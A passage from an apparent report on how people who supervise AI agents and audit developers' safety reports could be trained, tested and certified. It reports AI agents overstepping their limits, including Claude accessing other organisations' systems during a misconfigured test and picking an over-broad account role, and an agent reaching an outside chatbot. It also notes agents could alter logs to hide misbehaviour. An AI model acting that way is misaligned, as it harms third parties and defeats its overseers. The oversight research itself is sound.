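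These figures do not establish that experienced users supervise better. The study that reported them, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), notes that the default required approval for every action, so part of the shift may reflect people adjusting the product to their preferences. Those who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from other users at the start. And an interruption counts the same whether the user prevented serious harm or changed their mind about a minor detail. Counting sessions is therefore a poor substitute for testing an operator, even though it would be a convenient certification requirement.

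Since 14 August 2026, new Claude sessions on most individual and team plans have run in auto mode, in which an automated check decides whether to allow each action. The check refers the decision to a person after blocking three actions in a row or twenty in a session, and the agent sometimes asks for permission itself. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. Operators see fewer requests, but the ones they do see are more likely to be difficult, and operators may have lost track of what the agent was doing. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, so someone has to identify those changes before the agent starts.

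### Whether more skill would have prevented incidents

The retailer's deleted database has precedents, including the database erasures by Replit's coding agent that Dhanorkar and colleagues mention. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue that a person can intervene only if they understand enough to recognise when action is needed and have enough control to take it. More training after such an event can give the operator that understanding, but not the control.

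Better checking would probably have helped in four incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes tests of hacking ability built by an outside partner. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected, and it gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The people running the tests could have discovered the error beforehand by trying to reach a public website from the test machine. That check requires no deep knowledge of AI, only a willingness to verify the description of the set-up.

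Finding the incidents afterwards took a different skill. Someone had to check whether the search covered every test that might have had internet access. Anthropic first scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. An AI-run search had missed other transcripts of tests with internet access. Staff identified these in August while preparing material for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Even a perfect review of the original 141,000 transcripts would have missed the fourth incident, because its transcript was not among them.

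*AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) cites an incident at OpenAI that is harder to blame on a failure to notice. An agent had used the internet's address system to reach an outside chatbot. Automated monitoring flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. The timings do not show why. Training might have shortened the delay if the reviewer could not tell how serious the behaviour was, but it would have made little difference if the reviewer had to wait for somebody else's permission. An employer could distinguish these explanations with a drill that records when the operator decides to stop an agent and when the agent stops.

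Anthropic also describes three actions by Claude that its automated check blocked inside the company. In one, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, and Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In another, Claude tried to shut down processes across about two thousand groups of running programs, and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress. In the third, someone asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full control of the account.

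These are a company's own examples of its product working, but they show how much local knowledge an approval can require. An operator would have to know that the site was public, which jobs the processes supported, and what the role permitted. General training on agents could teach people to compare the action with the original request, which might be enough in the billing case, but it could not cover which jobs were running.

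AISI (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute, reported an incident in which a human reviewer stopped the most serious action.

Investigators and operators depend on records of what an agent did. Rein notes that current agents have left plenty of evidence of misbehaviour but warns that an agent that can tamper with the record could hide it. Anyone reconstructing an incident must therefore know which logs the agent could have altered. At the retailer, the database's own log would be better evidence than the coding agent's summary of its changes, provided the agent had no access to the log.

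### What auditors examine and conclude

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are among the clearest public examples of an outsider examining a developer's safeguards. Anthropic published its second such report, the 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), in August 2026. The section on misalignment, the danger that a model will act against its developers' intentions, makes eight main claims, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the company's analysis of possible threats is sufficient. An appendix describes how the company monitors its own use of the models.

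Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it redacted nothing. The reviewers say its feedback led to minor changes but did not alter their conclusions.

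The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that appeared only in the internal version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An auditor who checked only whether the conclusion was plausible could have approved the report, but these reviewers accepted the conclusion and rejected much of the reasoning. The reasoning matters to anyone who relies on the conclusion later, because if limited capability is what keeps the risk low, the conclusion may no longer hold as soon as a more capable model arrives.

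An auditor also cannot confirm that a report describes the safeguards accurately just by reading it. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary, notes that Anthropic had disclosed an eleven-month gap, which it had not noticed earlier, in a classifier (an automated filter) relevant to chemical and biological risks. An auditor who had only a document would have to rely on the company to find such a failure first. With access to the system, the auditor could look for it by sending the filter test cases and checking its records over the whole period.

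Other METR reviews used more evidence. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on internal materials, written answers and interviews with key employees. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assessed whether Anthropic had represented its evidence clearly and whether its analysis was rigorous. Auditors doing this work need to ask useful questions of people who know the system better than they do, and to recognise when an answer doesn't resolve the question. They also have to deliver bad news, as when METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), on the February 2026 report, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk.

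Auditors with more access can reach different findings. Anthropic shared a private version of its August report and extensive other data with METR for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. The reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk had been low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

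The public saw only part of the evidence for that judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published with the review, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessors found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and since readers could not examine it, they had to rely on the assessors' competence and independence. The assessors did list which important evidence they could and could not discuss, and a mock audit could test whether a candidate does the same.

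These documents show what auditors do but not how often they are right. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that developers do not yet make structured, standardised claims that outsiders could cleanly verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might undermine human control. A model may score well on an alignment benchmark only because training taught it to do well on that benchmark. Exam developers therefore have no reliable answer key for the hardest judgements in this kind of audit, but they could still test whether a candidate spots missing evidence or a conclusion that doesn't follow.

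Audits of ordinary business agents can use firmer criteria. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports a joint offering from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants. It combines an audit of an organisation's controls with quarterly technical tests. The partners describe it as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents.

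The pairing resembles Desai's division between assurance professionals and technical evaluators. At the retailer, one auditor might confirm that a rule requires approval for every deletion, while another tries to make the agent delete a record without approval. If the retailer changed the agent's model after the last round of tests, the auditors would have to decide how much of the earlier evidence still applied. The certification covers the system and its controls, not the retailer's operators or the auditors.

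### Skills for any agent and knowledge of a particular one

Some of these skills, such as recognising an overbroad permission or checking whether logs are complete, should carry over from one agent to another. Others depend on the system and the field. Gaube and colleagues distinguish subject experts, who judge individual outputs, from people trained to monitor AI systems. In their hospital example, a senior radiologist audits diagnoses while clinical safety officers watch for changes in the AI system's performance. A single operator at a small company may have to do both jobs. An outside body could certify the general skills and leave knowledge of a particular system or field to the kind of in-house approval that NIST suggests.

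The tasks below come from the observed work and from the operator's duty to repair damage. An employer or certification body would have to try out the suggested proofs before relying on them.

| Role and task | Skill needed with any agent | Knowledge of the particular system and field | Observable proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator: set permissions | Foresee harmful actions; recognise a rule that allows more than intended | What each account, role and data table can affect | Configures a test agent so that it can finish its task but cannot take several forbidden actions |
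| Operator: plan the task | State what the agent will not infer; divide the work into parts that people can check | Business rules, security needs and existing code or procedures | Finds a false assumption in a persuasive plan before work starts |
| Operator: approve actions | Compare each action with the request; stay attentive through many harmless prompts | What a command would change in this system | Refuses seeded dangerous actions late in a long session without refusing most safe ones |
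| Operator: monitor and stop | Notice departures from the plan; decide promptly when to halt | Normal behaviour for this agent; the procedure for stopping it | Stops a misbehaving test agent within a set time and confirms that it has stopped |
| Operator: review results | Choose what to read, test or sample; judge whether the tests are adequate | The code, policy or subject the agent worked on | Finds seeded faults, including some that the existing tests miss |
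| Operator: repair damage | Reconstruct events from records the agent could not alter | Backups, and which other systems depend on the data | Restores a test database and accounts for every change |
| Auditor: secure evidence | Identify what evidence a conclusion needs and what is missing | Where the organisation keeps its settings and logs; who runs the system | Requests the missing evidence in a mock audit and explains why it matters |
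| Auditor: test safeguards | Check that a safeguard works instead of relying on its description | How this system connects to networks, tools and data | Finds a disabled filter or an open internet connection in a test system |
| Auditor: search records | Check that the records are complete before sampling or searching them | Log formats and the periods when the agent was active | Discovers that a set of logs is missing, then finds a seeded incident in it |
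| Auditor: assess the argument | Separate a plausible conclusion from the reasons offered for it | The agent's capabilities and the harm possible in its field | Finds a planted gap in a safety report and states which conclusions still hold |
| Auditor: report findings | State uncertainty and limits on access; hold to an unwelcome finding | The criteria for the audit and its confidentiality terms | Keeps a justified adverse finding after the client objects and discloses any redactions |

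## Experiments on whether training improves oversight

Before paying for a course, an employer would want evidence that it helps operators catch more of an agent's mistakes. The most direct test is to train a randomly chosen group, then compare how many deliberately planted mistakes the trained and untrained people catch. Since 2025, researchers have run a growing number of experiments on people supervising agents, but most vary the display or the timing of checks and compare participants only by the skills they already had.

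### How to score an overseer

When an operator judges an agent's actions, flagging a faulty action is a hit and approving it is a miss. Flagging a sound action is a false alarm, and approving it is a correct rejection. The hit rate is the share of faulty actions flagged, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound actions flagged.

Suppose the retailer's coding agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 1 per cent are faulty. The engineer supervising it has a hit rate of 80 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent.

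| | 10 faulty actions | 990 sound actions |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer flags | 8 hits | about 50 false alarms |
| Engineer approves | 2 misses | about 940 correct rejections |

The engineer catches eight of the ten faults, but only about 14 per cent of the flags mark real faults, because sound actions vastly outnumber faulty ones. Colleagues who investigate six false alarms for every real fault may stop taking the flags seriously. Overall accuracy is misleading here because somebody who approved everything without reading it would be right 99 per cent of the time, while the engineer is right about 95 per cent of the time.

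Signal detection theory distinguishes between how well someone can tell faulty actions from sound ones and how readily they raise an alarm. It measures the first, called sensitivity, as d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. The engineer's hit rate of 0.8 and false-alarm rate of 0.05 convert to 0.84 and −1.64, so d′ is 0.84 − (−1.64), or about 2.5. A person who is guessing flags faulty and sound actions equally often, which gives a d′ of zero.

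A more nervous engineer might flag 95 per cent of faulty actions and 20 per cent of sound ones. This engineer's d′ is also about 2.5, so the two are equally good at telling sound actions from faulty ones, but the nervous one catches one or two more faults in every ten and raises about 150 more false alarms. A course that only made people afraid of AI could turn the first engineer into the second, and a trainer who counted only hits would think the course had worked. The extra false alarms might be worth accepting for irreversible database changes, but probably not for draft emails.

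This distinction affects how to interpret some published results. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice that was right in three trials out of four, participants using one interface overrode 43.8 per cent of the wrong advice, compared with 35.4 per cent for those using another. But they also overrode more of the correct advice, 32.2 per cent compared with 22.6 per cent. These rates give a d′ of about 0.31 for the first interface and 0.38 for the second, both closer to guessing than to the engineers' scores. The interface changed how often people followed the advice, with no detectable improvement in how well they judged it. Likewise, 13.6 per cent of Anthropic's testers refused a planted dangerous command, but this is only a hit rate, and interpreting it fully would require knowing how often they refused harmless commands.

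### How many of an agent's mistakes people catch

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the retailer's case. Thirty-six people who knew at least basic Python programming completed six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it visibly failed the supplied checks, and in two it passed the checks but broke a requirement. Participants were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality. They fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects, or 39 per cent.

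In 65 of the 71 misses, people did some checking beyond what the study required, so laziness doesn't explain most of them. But in 23 of those 65 cases the checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to keep a running total of a member's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A test with a cancelled charge would not have revealed the fault, but a test with a charge and an equal refund would have, because the total should have been zero.

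In 35 cases, participants produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, but in five of those they did not recognize what it meant. The skill they more often lacked was working out what might be wrong and devising a test for it. That is a more specific skill for trainers to teach than carefulness.

People also miss errors that agents make on the web. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. In the first, participants asked an agent whether a family would save money by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent estimated a child's ticket price because it could not find the real one, and only three of those participants noticed.

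The third study tested a new display that listed each task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants judged finished answers, half of which were wrong. They judged 77 per cent correctly with the new display and 73 per cent with the standard one. The published figures imply that they rejected 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display, so the gain came entirely from two fewer mistaken rejections of right answers.

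The new display helped people find errors faster, in about 230 seconds instead of 271. It also made people who accepted a wrong answer more confident (4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6), so operators' confidence is a poor basis for choosing between the displays.

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied manipulative web pages, such as those with boxes ticked in advance. Twenty-two people did some tasks themselves and supervised a recording of an agent doing others. According to the paper's text, supervision made the manipulation less successful in 14 of 16 tasks, but its table of results shows an improvement in ten, no change in four and a decline in two. Participants reported noticing no manipulation 66 per cent of the time when supervising and 59 per cent when working alone. Many had stopped the agent because it did something unexpected, without identifying the trick.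 Supervisors therefore seem to have been more ready to intervene rather than better at spotting manipulation. Some of the improvement was also due to the agent, which the researchers chose because it had avoided the most tricks unaided.

### What experience and training change

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation. Flight-simulator studies found that professional pilots failed to act on problems the automated system had missed and followed its faulty prompts without cross-checking. According to the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, error rates reached around 55 per cent even where the information needed to catch the mistake was available. These pilots had long flight training, so skill at the underlying job did not reliably prevent these errors.

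Skill does give partial protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut accuracy from about 80 per cent to 20 per cent among inexperienced readers, and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones.

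The most relevant trial of people with AI training is easy to misread. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) describes a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Half the physicians, chosen at random, received sound recommendations, while the rest received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

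Physicians given the faulty advice scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1 per cent of cases, compared with 90.5 per cent for the others. The advice contained errors in only half the cases, so the loss on those cases was probably about twice the average. Using the advice was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 per cent of participants in both groups consulted it.

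The trial shows that bad advice can still mislead physicians after a 20-hour course. It cannot show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it. Untrained physicians might also have lost 14 points, or they might have lost 30. To find out, researchers would need to split both trained and untrained physicians into two groups, one given sound advice and the other faulty advice. If faulty advice lowered scores by 24 points among untrained physicians and 14 among trained ones, the training would have prevented a loss of 10 points. A related trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, has the same limitation because all 60 physicians it enrolled were trained.

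*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested an exercise in which people act as a language model being trained. Participants scored higher on an AI literacy scale than an untrained control group (55.2 against 51.4), but the two groups' answers on recognising persuasion by AI and its influence on them hardly differed. A course can evidently raise general AI literacy without correcting a specific weakness, which is the kind operators are likely to have.

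Knowledge of the subject seems to matter more than familiarity with AI. In the coding experiment, advanced Python programmers fixed 57 per cent of the hidden defects, intermediate ones 39 per cent and beginners 17 per cent. Experience with agent tools made no detectable difference. The groups were small, with seven advanced programmers and six beginners, and the beginners fixed two defects between them. But *AI Knows Best?* (2025) found a similar pattern in judgements about tutoring. When an AI system supplied a wrong label without an explanation, tutors were wrong 66 per cent of the time and people recruited online 75.5 per cent. The tutors' modest advantage disappeared when the system gave written reasoning alone.

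Experience with AI may only change which kinds of explanation mislead people. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants made a choice and then saw an AI system's suggestion. Those without AI experience were misled most often by text explanations, switching to a wrong suggestion 73.3 per cent of the time. Those with experience were misled most often by bar charts, at 59 per cent. The experienced participants were also slightly less willing to switch when the suggestion was right and they were wrong. An employer hiring someone to supervise the retailer's coding agent should probably prefer a strong programmer who has rarely used agents to a weak one who uses them every day.

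Operators also need to know when their own checking has been inadequate, but in the coding experiment, participants rated their confidence four or five out of five in 34 of the 43 cases where they left a hidden defect in place. Participants saw their results after three tasks, but Dissanayake and colleagues found no evidence that this made their confidence more accurate. Ratings of thoroughness were more useful, because people who caught one defect and missed another tended to say they had been more thorough on the one they caught. An employer might therefore learn more by asking operators whether they checked a change more or less carefully than usual, rather than how sure they are. None of these experiments tested whether a course in AI literacy improves people's judgement of their own accuracy.

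The same feedback coincided with a rise in the share of hidden defects that participants fixed, from 28 per cent in the first round to 51 per cent in the second. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. Participants did not check more often in the second round, but more of them recognised the defect. They had to repair the code as well as flag it, so general suspicion alone could not have produced the gain.

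Practice with feedback is therefore the most promising kind of training in this evidence, but no participants were assigned to continue without it, so those who improved may simply have got used to the tasks. One participant said that failing a task had suggested a "trap in the questions" and prompted more thorough checking. Such wariness may not last, because participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had six people, so this result is a better reason to run a larger experiment than to design a course around it.

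### Whether the design of agents defeats skilled overseers

If overseers fail because of the systems they supervise, training them could be a waste of money. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that current agents undermine the abilities that supervision depends on, an effect it calls "oversight degrades the overseer". On this account, users must pursue their own goal while also judging the safety of each step. The agent produces plans, reasoning and tool calls faster than anyone can review them, and repeated approval requests wear people down. Less practice at the underlying work then erodes the skill needed to step in.

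The paper also describes how oversight could get worse over time. Developers may treat people's approvals as a sign that an agent did well. If tired operators approve whatever reads smoothly, training on those approvals will favour agents whose plans are easy to skim, and the next operators will have even less reason to look closely. The argument is plausible, but it comes from a position paper that draws on other people's studies and does not measure this feedback loop.

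The experiments show that skill matters even under current designs, since better programmers and more experienced radiologists caught more errors than colleagues using the same systems. Mitchell and colleagues do not claim otherwise. They argue that training will achieve little if an employer leaves the rest of the job unchanged. Their remedies include training in critical evaluation, regular work without AI, and assigning oversight to people with the relevant expertise. They also recommend planting faults for overseers to find, and giving anyone who misses one a break, a different task or retraining.

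Experiments that vary the interface support this weaker claim. The improved display that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built did not increase the number of errors people caught, which suggests that poor displays are not the main obstacle. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of users' reports of failures, likewise argues that making an agent's actions visible does not ensure effective oversight.

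Changing how people and agents divide the work appears to improve oversight more than training does. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of supervising agents on live websites with 48 participants. When supervision centred on a plan, agents took fewer problematic actions, but people's success in correcting visible ones did not improve as much. For the retailer, reviewing the coding agent's plan might prevent more damage than training the engineer to spot a bad command in progress. The engineer would then need training in how to find flaws in plans.

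The timing of checks also matters. An agent that completes each step correctly nine times in ten has only about a 35 per cent chance of getting through ten steps without an error. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) built a model that schedules checks by weighing the time a person spends on each one against the time needed to find a mistake later, correct it and redo the steps that followed. They tested the schedule with 48 people who supervised simulated agents in shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Following it cut the average time per task from 265 to 229 seconds compared with checking only at the end. It saved about 29 per cent of the time when the error came early, but took slightly longer when the error came late.

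These time savings suggest that an employer can make the same operator more productive by changing when the agent stops for a check. They don't show that people caught a larger share of errors. Operators who set their own checkpoints could learn to check sooner when steps are unreliable or slow to redo.

This evidence is weakest on workload and time limits, because none of these experiments randomly varied how many agents a person supervised or how long they had. In the coding experiment, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Checking for longer may have led them to the defect, but finding a defect also creates work. If time matters as much as the gap suggests, an employer who allows five minutes per review could cancel out the benefit of any course. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*,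 a review of medical education, reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify, which would make short reviews riskier for long and complicated work.

### From short experiments to working operators

Participants in these studies had reasons to be more alert than operators at work. They knew they were in a study, and many were told explicitly to decide whether an answer was correct. Faults were also far more common than an operator would normally meet, and people who go a long time without finding a fault may stop looking. A third of the coding tasks contained a hidden defect and half the answers in the display study were wrong, whereas the engineer in the worked example sees one faulty action in a hundred.

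Other conditions could have made participants perform worse than professionals. They had nothing to lose if the code failed, and one said the stakes felt too low to deserve much effort. They also worked on unfamiliar code with a tool that was new to them. Because some conditions could have improved performance and others could have worsened it, 39 per cent is not a usable estimate of the share of defects an experienced engineer would catch in the retailer's own code.

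Most participants were volunteers from universities or technology firms, and sessions often lasted an hour or less. The physicians and radiologists were professionals, but they judged advice on single cases rather than supervising an agent through a long series of actions. No study here followed people whose regular job is overseeing agents. None included auditors, so this evidence doesn't show whether a course would make someone better at finding a gap in a safety report.

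The samples are also too small to detect the sort of improvement a good course might produce. Suppose training raised the hit rate from 40 to 50 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, researchers would need roughly 385 seeded faults in each group. If every operator faced ten faults, each group would need at least 39 operators, and in practice more, because one person's results tend to resemble each other. At a realistic fault rate of 1 per cent, each operator would have to review 1,000 actions to encounter ten faults.

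A large employer could run such a trial while introducing a course it already planned to give everyone. It would choose at random which operators took the course first. Before the rest took it, the employer would plant the same faults in every operator's work and count both the faults caught and the false alarms.

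## Tests that measure competence in overseeing AI

Employers need a way to score how well people oversee AI agents so they can tell whether a course worked, and certification bodies need one to decide whom to pass. Researchers have built many tests of AI literacy, but apparently none that covers the whole job of supervising an agent. The main evidence is *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, September 2026), a review of 24 publications, most of which describe tests or questionnaires.

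### What existing tests cover

Verí sorts the measures into four domains. Knowledge and use covers what AI is, how it works and how to apply it. Epistemic oversight means checking the claims an AI system makes, for example by looking for their sources. Reliance calibration means relying on the system as much as its performance justifies. Operational control covers the decisions people face when an AI system can take actions as well as answer questions.

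A person can do well in one domain and badly in another. The retailer's engineer might give an excellent account of how language models work and still grant the coding agent write access for a job that only requires reading. For operational control, Verí lists seven things a supervisor should be able to do:

- give the agent the fewest permissions the task needs
- recognise when new evidence has made an approved plan wrong
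- keep a working version to return to, and choose between continuing, narrowing the task, going back, restarting and escalating
- keep the review of the work separate from the reasoning that produced it
- stop agents that work in parallel from interfering with each other, and plan how to combine their results
- look for independent evidence that the work is done instead of accepting the agent's report
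- finish with a record of which checks failed, were skipped or remain unverified

Verí found no validated test of individuals that covers all seven. Of the 20 entries in the review's comparison, 17 have no content on controlling agents. The other three are a questionnaire with a single item about customising an agent, a measure that scores how teams of people and agents behave in a game, and a scenario test for the US Navy.

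One person rated the tests, and no second coder checked the ratings. A second coder might have rated some tests differently, but probably would not have concluded that a multiple-choice test of AI concepts fully measures the ability to control agents. The review is more likely to have missed a test altogether. Verí extended an earlier systematic review with a targeted search that ended on 17 August 2026, and warns that newer scales may be missing.

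The list also has gaps. It overlaps heavily with the operator's tasks in the earlier table of tasks and skills, but it omits staying attentive through a long run of harmless requests. It also includes little of an independent auditor's work, such as noticing that a set of logs is incomplete.

### Whether people can rate themselves

Asking people to rate themselves is the cheapest way to assess them, and until recently most AI literacy scales did this, including 13 of the 16 in the earlier review. To see whether self-ratings agree with test results, Verí combined three studies in which the same people rated their own AI literacy and took an objective test. The correlation was .21 among 120 people, .04 among 514 and .05 among 2,131, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

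The pooled correlation between self-ratings and test scores was .055, with a 95 per cent interval from −.047 to .156. Even at the top of that interval, self-ratings would account for only about 2 per cent of the variation in test scores.

This estimate is less reliable than one would expect from 2,765 participants. All three studies came from one research programme, tested German-speaking adults and used versions of the same self-rating questionnaire. The largest study accounts for 77 per cent of the weight, and its figures are inconsistent. It reports a p-value of .11, but a correlation of .05 among 2,131 people should produce a p-value of about .02. A value of .11 would fit a sample of roughly 1,000. Verí kept the published correlation and the full sample size, and disclosed the problem. Without that study, the pooled correlation is .107, and the interval runs from −.747 to .828, which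 includes strong correlations in both directions.

The studies therefore can't establish how badly professional overseers misjudge their own competence. But an employer who wants to use self-ratings instead of a test needs evidence that self-ratings match test scores, and these studies provide very little.

### What the better tests ask and predict

Markus, Carolus and Wienrich (2025) introduced AICOS, a test of 51 multiple-choice questions, in *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy*. They began with 282 questions from existing tests and online courses, discarded many and wrote new ones to fill gaps. They tried the resulting 107 questions on 514 German speakers and chose the final 51 based on how well each question worked and what it covered. Some questions ask for definitions, such as the meaning of "prompt", and others present short cases.

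Markus and colleagues report a correlation of .42 between AICOS scores and a follow-up quiz as evidence that AICOS predicts performance. The quiz consisted of five multiple-choice questions on technical subjects, answered in the same session. The correlation is weak support for a claim about work because both tests measure knowledge. Markus and colleagues acknowledge that AICOS measures only knowledge and that knowledge often has a weak relationship with behaviour.

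GLAT (Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues, 2024), a test of 20 multiple-choice questions on generative AI, has better evidence behind it. One question is about what to do with an AI-written summary of a research paper, and the four options include accepting it, asking the AI for more detail and checking the original paper. Someone who knows the right answer may still not open the paper with forty summaries to get through. Another question is whether a language model can summarise the latest market trends in real time, and one answer option is that it can't because its training data may be out of date. That answer was better in 2024 than it is now for systems that search the web.

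Jin and colleagues then had 83 students with health-related backgrounds study charts of how two nurses had divided their time in a simulated ward, write a short analysis and answer six questions. The students did this once alone and once with a chatbot, with different data in the charts each time. Among students with equal unaided scores and chart-reading skill, those who scored one standard deviation higher on GLAT scored 0.22 standard deviations higher with the chatbot, on average. Self-rated skill with ChatGPT did not predict performance. Chart-reading skill was a stronger predictor than GLAT, at 0.32, which fits the earlier experiments in which knowledge of the subject mattered more than familiarity with AI.

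This is evidence of criterion validity, but for a skill other than oversight. Jin and colleagues designed the chatbot to be accurate, so the task measured how well students used its help, and a student could do very well without catching a mistake.

The Critical Thinking in AI Use Scale comes closer to measuring whether people check claims, although it relies on self-report. Its 13 items cover how much people verify AI output, want to understand how AI works and reflect on its wider effects. In one of the six studies behind the scale, 191 adults judged 12 statements from a chatbot, half of them false (Lau, Low and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use*). Some statements had a link to a relevant page, while others had an irrelevant link, a broken link or no link.

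People with higher scores on the scale judged more statements correctly, but the scores accounted for only about 6 per cent of the variation in accuracy. The relationship was clearest when the chatbot supplied no useful evidence, perhaps because high scorers looked for it elsewhere. The overall score did not reliably predict accuracy when a relevant page was one click away.

A certification body would have two further problems with this scale. When Lau and colleagues gave it to the same people two weeks apart, the scores correlated at .65. If the pass mark were the median and scores followed a bell curve, about 27 per cent of candidates would pass one sitting and fail the other. Candidates could also easily fake a high score, because they would know which answers to give. Lau and colleagues found that scores were unrelated to a general wish to look good, but their participants gained nothing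 from a high score, whereas candidates for a job or credential would.

### The US Navy's scenario test

*AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (Bogart, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to measure learning on a robotics course for the US Navy. The researchers started with an existing AI literacy test, then replaced about half its questions as outdated, debatable or irrelevant to the trainees' work. One discarded question was based on the assumption that people understand irony better than AI does.

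Scores did not rise significantly on either version after the course, although trainees improved on quizzes about the material they had studied. Each group had 13 trainees, so the tests could have missed a real gain. But trainees did significantly worse on questions about handling data after the course. The course had trainees practise the skill without dwelling on the terminology, so a test of terms was a poor measure of what they had learned.

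The researchers had also written multiple-choice scenarios for a competition at the end of the course. In one, an AI model predicts failures in aircraft landing gear, and its developers compare the predictions with engineers' reports that contain vague entries such as "general maintenance". Candidates have to work out that inconsistent labels may prevent the model from learning useful patterns. The original test, by contrast, included a question on which of four research fields is a subfield of AI.

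The competition included practical tasks that both tests could be compared with. In one, competitors used a robot's camera to photograph objects, labelled the images and trained a model to recognise them. Scores on the scenarios correlated at .61 with success at this task, compared with .43 for the revised literacy test. Scenario scores also correlated more strongly with how well competitors explained their decisions (.70 against .24), but less strongly with how well they collected and organised a set of images (.39 against .51). These figures come from the paper's table of results, but the paper's text contradicts the table about which task the literacy test predicted better.

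Only ten people completed every measure. With so few, the true correlation behind the observed .61 could be anywhere from about zero to .90, so the scenarios' apparent advantage may be chance. Competitors also took the scenario test only once, after the course, so the study doesn't show whether it detects learning. None of the tasks involved supervising an agent. The study gives good reason to write questions about decisions at work, but only weak evidence that such questions predict performance.

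### Testing people by having them do the work

Performance-based assessment removes the answer choices that scenario questions still supply, and it can resemble the job more or less closely. Morris and colleagues give the example of identifying an attacker's methods. Students could read about an attacker and write down typical tactics, or they could search a simulated database on a virtual network, test it for weaknesses with real tools and report what they found. Similarly, operators could explain which commands are dangerous, or they could supervise a test agent that eventually proposes one. Some certifications, such as Cisco's expert-level security certification, require both a written exam and a hands-on lab.

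Practical exams are harder to mark. Morris and colleagues suggest that an examiner might score one attempt on identifying tactics, explaining methods, judging risk, following procedure and using tools. Someone has to decide how much each score counts, and two experts may still disagree about the result. The examiner must also confirm that the work is the candidate's own. Some cybersecurity exams give candidates 24 hours with the test systems and then collect a written account, so a candidate could hand much of the work to an AI agent.

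Part of an operator's exam could be marked automatically, because the test system can record whether the candidate approved a destructive command and how long they took to stop the agent. An expert examiner would still have to mark how well the candidate repaired damage or wrote an audit report.

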